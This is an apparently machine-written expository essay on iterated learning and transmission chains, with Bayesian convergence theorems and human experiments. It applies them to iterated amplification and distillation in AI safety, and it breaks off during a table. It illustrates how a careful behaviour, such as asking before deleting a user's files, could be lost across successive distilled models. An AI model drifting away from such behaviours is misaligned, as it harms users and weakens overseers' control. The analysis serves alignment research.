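# Drift in chains of imitators: what iterated learning experiments predict for repeated distillation

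## Chains of learners and chains of distilled models

A transmission chain is a sequence of learners in which each one receives the output of the one before and produces material for the next, as in the party game Telephone (also called Chinese whispers). Psychologists have run such chains as experiments since 1932. In some of the earliest, an English participant read a Native American folk tale and later tried to recall it, then a second participant read only that recollection and tried to recall it in turn, and so on. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reports that the tales became much shorter and that their supernatural episodes, which made no sense to the English participants, disappeared or were replaced by more familiar events.

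The participants' task was to reproduce the story, but they changed it in a recognisable direction. This raises the question of whether repeated imitation in any chain preserves what the first member had and, if not, how the material changes. The question now has practical importance because some AI researchers have proposed building very capable systems through a similar chain, in which each model learns to imitate an improved version of the model before it. If such a chain drifts, its builders would want to know the direction in advance.

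### The vocabulary of chains

Each step of a chain is a generation, and the material that the first learner receives is the seed. In a typical study, as Mesoudi and Whiten describe it, researchers pass the same seed down several parallel chains, for example four chains of four people. They use several because a single chain cannot show whether its drift, the cumulative change along the chain, is directed or random. Drift is directed if all four chains drop the ghosts from a ghost story, and random if one chain garbles the hero's name while another loses the river. Directed drift lets researchers predict what the story will turn into, whereas random drift lets them predict little more than that detail will be lost.

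Iterated learning is a transmission chain in which each learner infers a rule, a language or a behaviour from examples and then uses it to produce examples for the next learner. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, treats language as the main case. A child hears sentences, works out a grammar, and later speaks sentences from which other children learn. No child hears every sentence of her language, and this limit on the data passed between generations is called the bottleneck. Kirby illustrates it with the phrase "cyan pentagon", which did not occur in Google's corpus of books when he wrote. English speakers understand the phrase at first sight because the language lets them build its meaning from the parts. A language that gave every meaning its own arbitrary signal would survive only if every learner met every signal.

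A learner who has seen only a sample must generalize beyond it, and the sample alone never determines how. A child who hears someone call a terrier a "dog" could take the word to cover only terriers, all dogs, or cats as well. Her inductive bias is whatever makes her favour one of these readings over the others that fit the same evidence. Modellers often represent this bias as a prior, which is the set of probabilities the learner assigns to hypotheses before seeing any data.

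An attractor is a form that chains move towards from many different seeds. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the meaning of "red" as an example. Children settle on much the same typical red as their neighbours, even though they hear the word applied to many different shades, because their colour vision makes one region of the spectrum stand out. It doesn't do this for "crimson" or "indigo", and speakers' ideas of those colours vary much more.

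Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, found four senses of "attractor" in the literature: a pattern in how individuals transform what they learn, a point around which variants cluster, a variant whose share of the population is growing, and an equilibrium at which a population settles. The first can apply without the second, since a population may transform its inputs in a regular way without the results ever clustering around one point. The clustering sense is the useful one for chains because it concerns where the material ends up. In all four senses, an attractor is a statistical summary of many small transformations and does not cause them. The causes are in the learners or their surroundings.

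### Where the method came from

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in his 1932 book *Remembering*, calling it serial reproduction. In *Experiments on Remembering* (reprinted 1995), his first chapter on the method, he explained that he had already studied how one person's memory of a passage changes over repeated recalls. He now wanted to see the combined effect of changes made by many people, because a rumour, a story or a decorative design gets its final form from a series of people. Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that he denied only that remembering is largely an accurate record, although later writers have often credited him with the stronger view that memory always distorts.

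Psychologists used serial reproduction for about two decades and then mostly dropped it. A related idea came from linguistics in the late 1990s, when several researchers built computer simulations of language passing from one artificial learner to the next. The best known is the iterated learning model of Simon Kirby, a linguist at Edinburgh. *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure* (2001) describes his simulation, which had no biological evolution, natural selection or reward for communicating well. The first learners in such simulations received random pairings of signals and meanings, but after enough generations the language became regular, with parts of each signal standing for parts of the meaning.

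In a random language, a few pairings look alike by chance. A learner who sees only some of the pairings extends the accidental pattern to meanings it has not met, so the next learner sees more instances of the pattern and extends it further. The pattern spreads because of this limit on what each learner sees, called the bottleneck, and up to a point a tighter bottleneck produced regularity faster. The programmers could have built the regularity into the learning algorithms without noticing, and Kirby concedes that it was hard to tell what each algorithm assumed. That worry led to a mathematical treatment that makes the learner's bias explicit. According to *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014), its central theorem is that under certain assumptions a long enough chain ends up reflecting the learners' prior, whatever the seed was.

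The notion of attraction comes from anthropology. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* traces it to Dan Sperber and a group of colleagues who wanted to explain why religious ideas, social categories and beliefs about plants and animals show regularities across cultures. Sperber's answer was that people rebuild what they learn rather than simply copying it. Claidière and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. A pure copier would write down the mistake and pass it on, but a student who knows the word writes it correctly, usually without noticing the error.

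Rebuilding can therefore keep a chain stable, as Sperber illustrates with a thought experiment. Each person in a chain looks at a drawing for ten seconds and redraws it ten minutes later. If the drawing is a meaningless scribble, the copies should stray further from the original at every step. If it is a five-pointed star drawn in a single line, the tenth version should be about as good as the second, because everyone already knows what a star is and draws one. Their skill at copying has little to do with it. A chain that preserves its seed may just have started at an attractor, in which case its stability is no evidence that it would preserve another seed equally well.

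### Amplification and distillation

In machine learning, distillation means training a model to imitate the outputs of another model or system, usually one that is slower or more expensive to run. Amplification means making a model more capable by giving it more computation, for instance by letting many copies of it work on parts of a question. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, combined the two. Its neural network could suggest a move without looking ahead. A search procedure found better moves by running the network many times to explore possible continuations. The network was then trained to predict the moves the search had chosen, and the process repeated with the improved network until the search no longer changed the network's choice of moves.

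Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI when he published the scheme's first experiments, proposed to carry this loop over to tasks that have no scoreboard. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarises his scheme, uses the example of a personal assistant. The loop starts with a person, H, and a model, A[0], that has learned to do the job as H would: it reads instructions, writes emails and arranges meetings. A[0] has no abilities that H lacks, but it is faster, and H can run many copies at once. So H gives one copy the client's recurring meetings to schedule, another the lunch order and another the personal budget, and combines what comes back. The combined system, Amplify(H, A[0]), costs far more to run than A[0] and makes better decisions. Training then produces A[1], a single fast model that imitates those better decisions. A[1] is the successor.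 H goes to work with copies of A[1], training produces A[2], and the cycle repeats:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the same procedure as repeatedly training a model M to imitate a human who answers questions with access to M. A reader commenting on the guest post considers the simplest case, in which A[0] is useless and H consults two copies in every round. A[1] then imitates one person, A[2] imitates a person with two such helpers (three people in all), and A[n] imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1, which is 1,023 people after ten rounds.

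Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the scheme into a working procedure and tested it on toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human, H. H receives a question, asks the current model X a fixed number of subquestions one at a time, and then writes a final answer. Because human time is scarce, a second model learns from the records to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies. This model and copies of X then generate the question-and-answer pairs on which X trains. All of these steps run at the same time, and X's training target changes as X improves. A learner's bias could therefore enter at either of two imitation steps, when the second model imitates H or when X imitates that model working with copies of X.

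The argument for the scheme's safety proceeds by induction. A[0] behaves well because it does what H would do. The amplified system behaves well because H directs it and each copy still acts as H would. A[1] behaves well if training passes on that system's behaviour without adding new aims and without "losing important aspects of what H values", as the guest post puts it. The same reasoning must also hold for A[2] and every later successor. One of the guest post's necessary, but probably not sufficient, conditions is that both amplification and distillation preserve alignment, meaning the fit between what the system does and what its user wants. Whether they would is disputed, and *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* sets out one critic's objections.

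Small losses add up over repeated distillation. Suppose, to invent a figure, that each round kept 99 per cent of some quality and nothing restored the rest. After fifty rounds, about 60 per cent would remain. Even this calculation may be too simple, because something else would take the place of what was lost. When the people in Bartlett's chains lost a supernatural episode, they often replaced it with something familiar. Similarly, a model that has lost part of H's judgement still has to answer the question, and it will give whatever answer its training and design make most likely.

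Distillation also looks more like rebuilding than copying, because the successor learns from the amplified system's answers, and many different internal procedures could produce the same answers. Christiano and colleagues expect that the trained model may solve a task in a totally different way from the human's decomposition. They regard this flexibility as important, since working through every piece separately is often inefficient. That seems right for ability, but when the aim is to preserve a person's values, the same flexibility means that the successor's inductive bias determines which of those procedures it learns.

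### The two chains side by side

*Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* already compares human and machine learners. It matches a language learner's hypothesis to a trained model, and successive generations of speakers to successive rounds of training. The same comparison applies to Christiano's loop as follows.

| | Human transmission chain | Amplify-and-distil loop |
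|---|---|---|
| Learner | A new person in each generation | A model that learns to imitate its amplified predecessor |
| Data passed on | A retelling, a drawing, or examples of a language | Questions with the amplified system's answers |
| Bottleneck | What one person can remember, or the subset of examples that the experimenter hands on | The questions chosen for training, and the number of human decisions available to imitate (tens of thousands of examples in the 2018 toy problems) |
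| Source of correction | Often only the learner's own knowledge, which can repair the material or distort it | The human who directs the copies; no external measure of a good answer |

Bartlett's chains and Christiano's loop differ most in how far errors can be corrected. From the second participant onwards, nobody in Bartlett's chains could check a version against the original tale. In Christiano's loop the same kind of human judgement returns in every round, which is a reason to expect less drift, though how much less is hard to say. AlphaGo Zero could use the rules of Go to determine who had won. Christiano and colleagues have no equivalent, and their objective depends entirely on how the human coordinates copies of the model, X. They also suggest that once X is very sophisticated the human might delegate even the choice of subquestions, so the human's share of the work could shrink as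 the chain grows. When a model stands in for the human, as in their procedure, the correction itself also passes through a learner.

Amplification has no obvious counterpart in the folk-tale chains either. Bartlett's participants had no extra time or helpers to improve the story before passing it on. The extra computation in amplification might undo the previous round's distortions, or it might entrench them further in the next set of answers. The comparison therefore needs testing, and whether it holds depends on whether H's corrections or the successors' own biases have more influence on the direction of the chain.

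## What the mathematics of learning chains predicts

Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, avoided the problem of hidden biases in Kirby's simulations by analysing learners whose prior is stated explicitly. They proved that in a long enough chain of such learners, each language appears with a frequency equal to its prior probability. The proof relies on several assumptions, and relaxing any one of them can change the final distribution of languages. For chains of trained models, the cases where these assumptions fail probably matter more than the theorem.

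### Why sampling learners end at their prior

Let h be a hypothesis, such as a language, and let d be the data a learner receives, such as a set of sentences. The learner's prior gives each hypothesis a probability, P(h). She also knows how likely a speaker of each language would be to produce any given set of sentences, P(d|h). Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / P(d)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the learner has seen the data. The divisor P(d) is the sum of P(d|h) P(h) over all hypotheses, which makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. Suppose the prior gives language L1 a probability of 0.6 and L2 a probability of 0.4, and a speaker of L2 is twice as likely as a speaker of L1 to produce the sentences in the data. Multiplying each prior by its relative likelihood gives 0.6 for L1 and 0.8 for L2. Dividing by their sum,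 1.4, lowers L1's probability from 60 to 43 per cent.

Bayes' rule does not determine which language the learner will speak. Griffiths and Kalish began with learners who sample from the posterior, so the learner in this example would speak L1 with a probability of 43 per cent. People often choose among options in proportion to how probable they think each one is, which psychologists call probability matching. The learner then uses the chosen language to produce sentences for the next learner, who has the same prior and repeats the process.

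What the next learner speaks depends on the present learner's language and on nothing earlier, which makes the sequence of languages a Markov chain. Its behaviour follows from a table of transition probabilities. Write q_ij for the probability that a learner ends up with language i when her teacher speaks language j:

q_ij = Σ_d P(i|d) P(d|j)

The sum runs over every set of sentences the teacher might produce. Each term is the probability that the teacher produces those sentences multiplied by the probability that the learner infers language i from them.

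A stationary distribution is a set of probabilities for the languages that another generation leaves unchanged. To see that the prior is one, suppose the teacher speaks each language j with its prior probability, P(j). The probability that her pupil speaks language i is then

Σ_j q_ij P(j) = Σ_d P(i|d) Σ_j P(d|j) P(j)

= Σ_d P(i|d) P(d)

= Σ_d P(d|i) P(i)

= P(i)

The first line substitutes the definition of q_ij and swaps the order of the sums. The inner sum is then P(d) by definition. By Bayes' rule, P(i|d) P(d) equals P(d|i) P(i). In the last step, the probabilities of everything a speaker of language i might say add up to one, which leaves the prior probability of language i.

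A standard result about Markov chains is that a chain has only one stationary distribution, and approaches it from every starting point, if it can eventually get from any language to any other and does not cycle between them with a fixed period. Mathematicians call such a chain ergodic. Intuitively, the seed loses its influence because it enters the process only once, while every new learner applies the prior again.

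"Convergence" here means that the probability of each language settles to a fixed value. A single chain keeps moving among the languages indefinitely, spending more time on those with a higher prior. Griffiths and Kalish point out that many earlier simulations ended when the language reached a steady state, which shouldn't happen in an ergodic chain. It is therefore unclear how far the theorem applies to those simulations.

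The prior in this theorem also need not be innate. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, treat it as a measure of how much evidence a learner would need before adopting a language. It reflects memory limits, general learning habits, and knowledge from other sources. For a language model, that would include everything it learned in training before its turn in the chain.

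### What the seed and the bottleneck can change

The result does not depend on the seed or the amount of data. This was surprising because Kirby and others had used the bottleneck to explain why language is regular. Griffiths and Kalish checked the result on a small version of those simulations, with four meanings and four possible signals. Four of the 260 languages in their model were compositional, so each part of a signal stood for part of its meaning. The other 256 assigned signals arbitrarily.

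In one set of runs, the prior gave half its probability to the four compositional languages, which made each of them 64 times as probable as any one arbitrary language. Over 10,000 generations, the chains used the compositional languages about half the time, whether each learner saw one, three or ten examples. When the prior gave these languages a combined probability of only 1 per cent, they rarely appeared, even with a tight bottleneck.

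Chains changed more slowly when learners saw more data. With ten examples per learner, some compositional languages lasted for hundreds of generations before an unlucky set of examples caused the chain to switch to a different language. An observer who saw only a hundred generations of such a chain could easily conclude that transmission was faithful.

### A worked case with two outcomes

The gap between the short run and the long run is easiest to see with two languages. Let q21 be the probability that a learner acquires L2 from a speaker of L1, and q12 the probability that a learner acquires L1 from a speaker of L2. In the long run, the probability flowing out of L1 in each generation must equal the probability flowing back in, so L1's share settles at

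q12 / (q12 + q21)

The speed of convergence depends on the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix, which here equals 1 − q12 − q21. Each generation multiplies the remaining distance to the long-run share by this eigenvalue, so a value close to 1 means slow change.

Suppose L1 is a careful behaviour in a chain of AI models, such as asking before deleting a user's files, and L2 is its absence. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a successor loses the behaviour with probability 0.01 if its predecessor had it, and regains it with probability 0.001 if its predecessor lacked it. In the long run, the share of models with the behaviour is 0.001/0.011, or about 9 per cent. The second eigenvalue is 0.989, so the gap between the probability that a model has the behaviour and this long-run share halves about every 63 generations. If the first model has the behaviour, its tenth successor has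 about a 90 per cent chance of having it too.

Testing ten generations would reveal almost nothing about the limit. The table keeps the loss rate at 0.01 and varies only the recovery rate, which is invented.

| Chance of regaining the behaviour, per generation | Share after 10 generations | Share after 100 generations | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 90.5% | 39.2% | 9.1% |
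| 0.01 | 90.9% | 56.6% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The first three rows would be nearly impossible to tell apart in a ten-generation experiment, yet their limits range from zero to one half. An experimenter could learn more by starting some chains from models that lack the behaviour and counting how often it returns. Studies that start only from models with the behaviour measure the loss rate but barely measure the recovery rate, which matters just as much to the outcome.

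The proof shows that, for sampling learners, q12 and q21 must be in the same ratio as the prior probabilities of the two languages, so a long-run share of 9 per cent means that the learners' prior probability for the careful behaviour was 1 in 11. Clearer data would lower both rates without changing their ratio. If both fell to a tenth of their values, the halving time would rise to about 630 generations, but the long-run share would still be 9 per cent.

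### Learners that pick the most probable hypothesis

A learner could instead choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Maximising gives her the best chance of recovering what her teacher had in mind, so it seems the more sensible policy. It also greatly changes the outcome of the chain.

Griffiths and Kalish show the difference with a language of one word, "Gavagai!", which speakers shout at some objects and not at others. Two versions of the language, L1 and L2, agree on half of all objects and have prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Speakers make a mistake 5 per cent of the time, and each learner sees one object and hears whether the teacher shouts. With sampling learners, the probability of L1 quickly approaches its prior of 60 per cent, and the remaining distance shrinks by about three-fifths in each generation.

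With maximisers, L1's long-run share is about 95 per cent. Half the time the learner sees an object on which the versions agree, so the evidence favours neither. A sampler then picks L1 with a probability of 0.6, while a maximiser picks it every time. Adding the cases in which a speaker of L2 makes a misleading mistake brings the probability of moving from L2 to L1 to q12 = 0.525. A learner moves from L1 to L2 only when the object distinguishes them and the teacher errs, so q21 = 0.025. The calculation no longer uses the strength of the prior, so a prior of 0.51 in favour of L1 would give the same share.

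Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, found a much larger exaggeration in a model where a language sorts four meanings into four classes, as verbs fall into conjugations. The language is fully regular if all four meanings share a class. Their prior had only a weak preference for regularity. It gave the four fully regular languages, out of 256, a combined probability of about 2.3 per cent. Multiplying the paper's figures for a single language by four gives the combined long-run shares for maximisers, with a 5 per cent error rate:

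| Examples each learner sees | Combined share of the fully regular languages |
|---|---|
| Prior, for comparison | 2.3% |
| 10 | 58% |
| 6 | 70% |
| 3 | 84% |

Here the bottleneck matters, in the direction Kirby's simulations had suggested. Dowman and colleagues conclude that the outcome often depends on the order in which the prior ranks the languages, and not on how strong the prior is. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) also concluded, in a later journal article with the same title, *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases. The worrying implication for distillation is that a bias too slight to notice in one trained model could dominate a long chain of them.

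Dowman and colleagues also varied how often each meaning came up. Frequent meanings could stay irregular because learners nearly always heard an example of them, while rare ones tended to follow the majority pattern. Similarly, the ten most common verbs in English all have irregular past tenses. If trained models behave similarly, drift should appear first in situations that the training data seldom covers. Many safety-relevant situations are rare, so an average score over common questions could miss it.

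Maximisers amplify weak biases in many cases, but the outcome also depends on how the hypotheses overlap. Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, describe three hypotheses with prior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. When each maximiser saw one observation, the three hypotheses ended with equal shares and the prior had no influence. This happens if each hypothesis gives a different observation a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. A single observation is then just strong enough to outweigh the prior, so every learner adopts the hypothesis that matches what she saw. With two observations, maximisers exaggerated the prior, and the shares became roughly 83, 15 and 3 per cent, because the prior decided between hypotheses when the two observations differed.

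Researchers have not settled whether people are samplers or maximisers. *Model 16*, a tutorial on simulating these chains, cites experiments in which adults and children look more like samplers, but also an argument that natural selection would favour maximisers.

### Several teachers and unlike learners

Griffiths and Kalish extended their theorem from chains to very large populations, in which the share of people using each language also converges to the prior. Each learner still has only one teacher in that extension. In *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, Smith (2009) had learners hear each sentence from a different, randomly chosen member of the previous generation. His learners were samplers choosing between two grammars, with a prior of 0.6 for one and a 5 per cent error rate.

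When each learner had one teacher, the favoured grammar settled at 60 per cent of the population. When each learner heard three sentences from several teachers, and both grammars were equally common at the start, it settled at about 98 per cent. Weakening the prior to 0.51 hardly changed this. With several teachers, unlike with one, the result also depended on the starting mix, and the other grammar took over if the favoured one began with less than about 45 per cent of the population.

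The cause is a form of conformity that follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a learner hears two sentences typical of one grammar and one typical of another. She assumes that all three come from a single grammar, so at least one must be a mistake. At a 5 per cent error rate, the three sentences are 19 times as likely under the majority grammar as under its rival. If she has no prior preference, she will therefore choose the majority grammar about 95 per cent of the time, even though only two-thirds of the sentences she heard were typical of it. Each generation enlarges the majority. More data strengthens this effect, whereas Dowman and colleagues found the reverse for maximisers with one teacher.

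Smith's learners wrongly assume that their data comes from a single speaker. Ferdinand and Zuidema trace their own similar result to the same mistake, since none of the hypotheses their learners consider describes a mixture of speakers. Smith accepts that the original theorem might hold again if learners allowed for several speakers. His result is still relevant to model training, because a data set pooled from several models may not record which model wrote what. In his more complicated simulations, some languages with fairly high priors even ended up rarer than languages with the lowest prior.

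The theorem also needs every learner to have the same prior. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues found in simulations that a chain of learners with different priors often doesn't end at the average of those priors, because the learners with the most extreme biases have a disproportionate effect. *Model 16* repeats one of their simulations. Each learner hears ten sentences, each with the subject either before or after the verb, and estimates how often the language puts the subject before the verb. Half the learners have a weak prior with a mean of two-thirds, and the other half have a strong prior with a mean of one-eleventh.

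On its own, the first group would eventually average 6.7 subject-first sentences in ten, and the second group 0.9. The midpoint is 3.8, but a short calculation from the simulation's settings gives an average of 2.7 for the mixed chain. The second group has about 69 per cent of the influence on this long-run average because its learners are more strongly biased. They act as if they had already heard eleven sentences before the chain's ten, while the first group's learners act as if they had heard three.

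Ferdinand and Zuidema did find a plain average for samplers with different priors, in a small model where every generation had the same mix of learners and all of them saw the same pooled data. The distortion therefore depends on how the chain is arranged. Navarro and colleagues' result is still a problem for anyone who uses chains to measure people's priors, as psychologists have done for tasks such as learning mathematical functions. If the participants differ, the end of the chain may reflect only those with the strongest priors.

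### Languages that fit the world

Griffiths and Kalish assume in their proof that the things people talk about give the learner no information about the language. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, thought this implausible. If the objects around a learner fall into a cluster of small ones and a cluster of large ones, she may expect the language to have words for "small" and "large" before she hears anyone speak.

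Write x for the objects a learner sees and Q(x) for how often the world presents them. The learner's starting point is now P(h|x), her expectation about the language given those objects. Provided each learner sees a representative sample of the world, the same algebra gives a chain that ends approximately at

Σ_x P(h|x) Q(x)

This is the average expectation of learners who have seen the world but heard no words. It can also be called a prior, so the result amends Griffiths and Kalish's theorem more than it overturns it. The practical difference is that two groups with the same minds but different surroundings should end up with different languages.

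Perfors and Navarro tested this with squares that varied in size and shade. In the size condition the sizes had a wide gap in the middle, in the shade condition the shades did, and in the control condition both varied evenly. The first participant in each chain learned 36 random three-letter words for 36 squares. Each later participant trained on half of the previous participant's words and then named all 36 squares. After 20 participants, the words in the size condition divided the squares mainly by size, and those in the shade condition mainly by shade. The match to the expected grouping averaged about 0.70 in both conditions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The words in the control condition matched neither grouping.

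Each condition had only two chains, and the paper calls the results preliminary, but all four chains with a gap matched the theory's prediction. In a distillation loop, the questions that the builders choose for training correspond to the objects. Changing the questions might therefore change where the chain ends, even if no learner ever checks an answer against the world.

### Chains that keep a trace of the seed

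The theorem fails when a chain has a sink, or absorbing state, which it can enter but never leave. If two languages have no sentences in common and nobody makes mistakes, speakers of L1 produce only pupils who speak L1, and likewise for L2. Both q12 and q21 are then zero, so each language is a sink and the chain keeps its seed for ever. The seed can have a lasting effect only if there are at least two sinks, because a single sink that every chain can reach erases the seed as thoroughly as an ergodic chain does.

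Unbiased maximisers in the word-order task show how sinks can arise without perfect copying. A learner with no prior preference who hears eight subject-first sentences out of ten settles on a rate of 0.8. Her own ten sentences are random draws at that rate, so the next learner may hear seven or nine. Through this random drift, some learner eventually hears ten out of ten, or none, and every later learner then uses only one order. Because the draws don't shift the rate up or down on average, a chain seeded with eight out of ten has an 80 per cent chance of ending at ten and a 20 per cent chance of ending at zero.

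A few biased learners are enough to give the drift a direction. *Model 16* adds 5 per cent of learners with an extreme preference for the verb-first order to a population of unbiased maximisers. Chains can then no longer stay at ten out of ten, because a biased learner eventually takes over and produces mostly verb-first sentences, but they still stay at zero once they reach it. By calculation from the tutorial's settings, chains that start at five should average about two after 20 generations, and every chain should eventually reach zero. The unbiased 95 per cent cannot prevent this, because they only copy the rate they hear.

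True sinks may be rare in practice, but states that chains almost never leave could have much the same effect. In Griffiths and Kalish's model of 260 languages, maximisers who favoured compositional languages moved between them only after production errors, so the chains converged very slowly. A chain's limit is of little interest if the chain runs for 20 generations but would need thousands to lose the influence of its seed.

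### A chain of trained models that can be solved exactly

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analysed self-distillation, a simple chain of trained models. A model trains on labelled examples, then a fresh model of the same design trains on the first model's predictions for the same inputs, and the process can repeat any number of times. Researchers had noticed that the student often did better than its teacher on new examples, which was puzzling because the student had received no new information about the task.

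The models in the analysis perform kernel regression, which fits a curve to data while penalising curves that are too complicated. The penalty is a form of regularisation, a general name for measures that stop a model from fitting the noise in its data. The mathematics is simplest if the penalty has the same strength, c, in every round. One can split the training labels into separate patterns, from broad trends to point-to-point wiggles. Each pattern has a number d, which is large for patterns the model fits easily and small for the rest. Fitting the curve multiplies each pattern by d/(d + c). The next model trains on what remains and multiplies by the same factor again, so after t rounds the surviving fraction is

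(d / (d + c))^t

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the factor is 0.99 for the true trend in the data and 0.5 for the noise. After five rounds, 95 per cent of the trend and 3 per cent of the noise remain, so the fifth model is probably better than the first. After 500 rounds, however, less than 1 per cent of the trend is left. Mobahi and colleagues fix the amount of training error allowed in each round, so the penalty changes from round to round, but the pattern is similar. Each round leaves fewer of the basic components from which the model can build its curve. A few rounds may therefore reduce overfitting, but many lead to underfitting, where the model is too simple for the data.

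This chain is closely related to the Bayesian ones, because kernel regression with this penalty picks the most probable curve under a prior that peaks at a flat line at zero. Repeated self-distillation is thus a chain of maximisers with no noise in transmission, and it moves toward the peak of their shared prior. The early improvement depends on the true curve being smoother than the noise, as the prior implies. A correct but rare exception to a general trend can closely resemble noise, and repeated distillation would then remove it too.

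### What the theorems leave open for neural networks

Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, can count as a form of maximising. If so, their exact theorem about samplers does not apply to networks, leaving only the rougher result that a chain of maximisers tends to gather around the peaks of the prior. The theorem concerns how a learner chooses a hypothesis, so a language model is not a sampler in this sense just because it chooses its words at random. Training normally produces one set of weights, and all the random words come from that set. However, learners who average their predictions over all hypotheses pass on data in the same way as samplers, and a network might approximate such an average. Ren and colleagues have since extended the Bayesian analysis to language models.

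Even if we knew which theorem applied, we would need the learner's prior to predict where a chain ends. Griffiths and Kalish could write down a probability for each of their 260 languages, but nobody can do this for a large network and a behaviour such as asking before deleting files. Running a chain to see where it ends would reveal something about the network's bias, but a prior inferred from that result can't then be used to predict it independently.

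The theorems also assume the same learner in every generation. AI developers change the size, design and training of their models, so the tenth successor may have a different bias from the first. If each model starts from its predecessor's weights, training also changes the prior that the next model inherits. A fixed prior is more plausible when every generation starts from the same initial weights and receives only data from its predecessor.

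Amplification breaks another assumption of the Bayesian chains, that a learner's output comes from the hypothesis she has just inferred. In Christiano's loop, the output comes from the amplified system, which may correct errors from the last round of training. In the invented two-outcome example, such corrections would raise the recovery rate. If amplification restored the careful behaviour in one out of ten cases where a model had lost it, the long-run share would rise from 9 per cent to about 91. The recovery rate can't be calculated from the theorems in advance, so it has to be measured in experiments.

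## Human chains that learn rules and languages

The convergence theorem is about idealised learners, and people may not behave like them. Kirby mentions that human biases may differ from the ones modellers build into simulations of language evolution, and that the predicted changes may be too slow to matter outside a computer. Since 2007, psychologists and linguists have tried to settle both doubts by running the chains with people, who learn either a rule or a small invented language.

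### Four seeds and one straight line

In 2007 Kalish and Griffiths, with the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, tested the theorem on 288 psychology students. The students had to work out how the height of one bar depended on the width of another. On each trial the student saw a blue bar, set the height of a red bar with a slider, and then saw a yellow bar that showed the correct height. After 50 trials the student answered 50 more without feedback, half of them for widths that had not come up in training. Those 50 answers, right or wrong, became the training examples for the next student, who did not know they came from another person.

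The first student in each chain learned one of four relations, in which height rose steadily with width, fell steadily, followed a U-shaped curve, or was unrelated to width. Each relation started eight chains of nine students. Of the 32 chains, 28 ended at a rising straight line, which they reached in only a few generations.

Few experiments test whether the seed matters as cleanly as the one by Kalish and colleagues. Bartlett had no independent measure of what his participants expected a story to be like, so he had to infer their biases from the changes he observed. Kalish and colleagues could predict the end point before they ran any chains, because earlier studies had found that people's first guesses follow a rising line and that a rising line takes the least training to learn. Their seeds included both a rising line and its opposite, a falling line. At least five of the eight chains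 that began with a falling line ended with a rising one. A general tendency to lose detail can't explain this result, because the two lines are equally simple.

The eight chains that began with a rising line hardly changed, because they started at the attractor. Three chains ended at a falling line, and one had not settled by the ninth generation. Eleven chains passed on a falling line at some point, including three that had started from the U-shaped curve or from random pairs, so students sometimes arrived at a falling line even when the seed was not one. The theorem allows for this, because a hypothesis with a small prior probability should still appear in a small share of chains. The seed may also have had some lasting influence, since two of the three chains that ended at a falling line had started from one. It is hard to tell with so few chains, because chance alone would produce a split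 at least that uneven about one time in seven. Kalish and colleagues accept that they would need much more data to show that the chains had reached their stationary distribution.

### Languages that lose their words

Many parts of a language can change at once, and nobody knew in advance what people would turn one into. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) recruited 80 students to learn an "alien" language with words for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle in black, blue or red that moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. In the seed language, every picture had its own random word of two to four syllables. Each student trained on about half of the pictures and then typed a word for all 27. A new random half of those answers went to the next student. The students were trying to reproduce the language and had no thought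 of improving it. Many did not notice that the test included unfamiliar pictures, and none guessed that the experiment involved passing a language on.

In the first experiment, four chains of ten students reduced the 27 words to between two and five. By the eighth generation of one chain, everything that moved horizontally was called "tuge" and everything that spiralled was called "poi", while bouncing objects had a different word for each shape. Those five words covered all 27 pictures, and a student who had seen only half of them could name the rest correctly.

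The ambiguity had to follow a pattern for this to work. If one word had meant both a black spiralling triangle and a red bouncing square, a learner could have picked up both uses only by seeing both pictures.

Kirby and colleagues measured how much each student's words differed from the previous student's, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for entirely different. This error fell by an average of 0.75 between the start and the end of the chains, and some late students reproduced their predecessor's language perfectly. But the languages also lost most of what they could express. In all four chains, the words eventually stopped distinguishing colours, and one student remarked that colour was not important to the aliens who supposedly spoke the language. A developer who checked only how well each successor matched its predecessor could miss a similar loss, because the match is likely to improve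 as the behaviour becomes simpler.

In the second experiment, the researchers added a filter between generations. If a student had used the same word for several of the pictures due to be passed on, the researchers kept one of those pictures, chosen at random, and left the others out of the next student's training. The students' task was the same as before, and they could not have known about the filter. The table gives the number of different words in each of the four chains.

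| Generation | No filter | Ambiguous words filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 27, 27, 27, 27 | 27, 27, 27, 27 |
| 1 | 17, 17, 24, 23 | 23, 26, 11, 19 |
| 5 | 4, 6, 5, 11 | 21, 16, 17, 17 |
| 10 | 2, 4, 5, 4 | 16, 12, 12, 23 |

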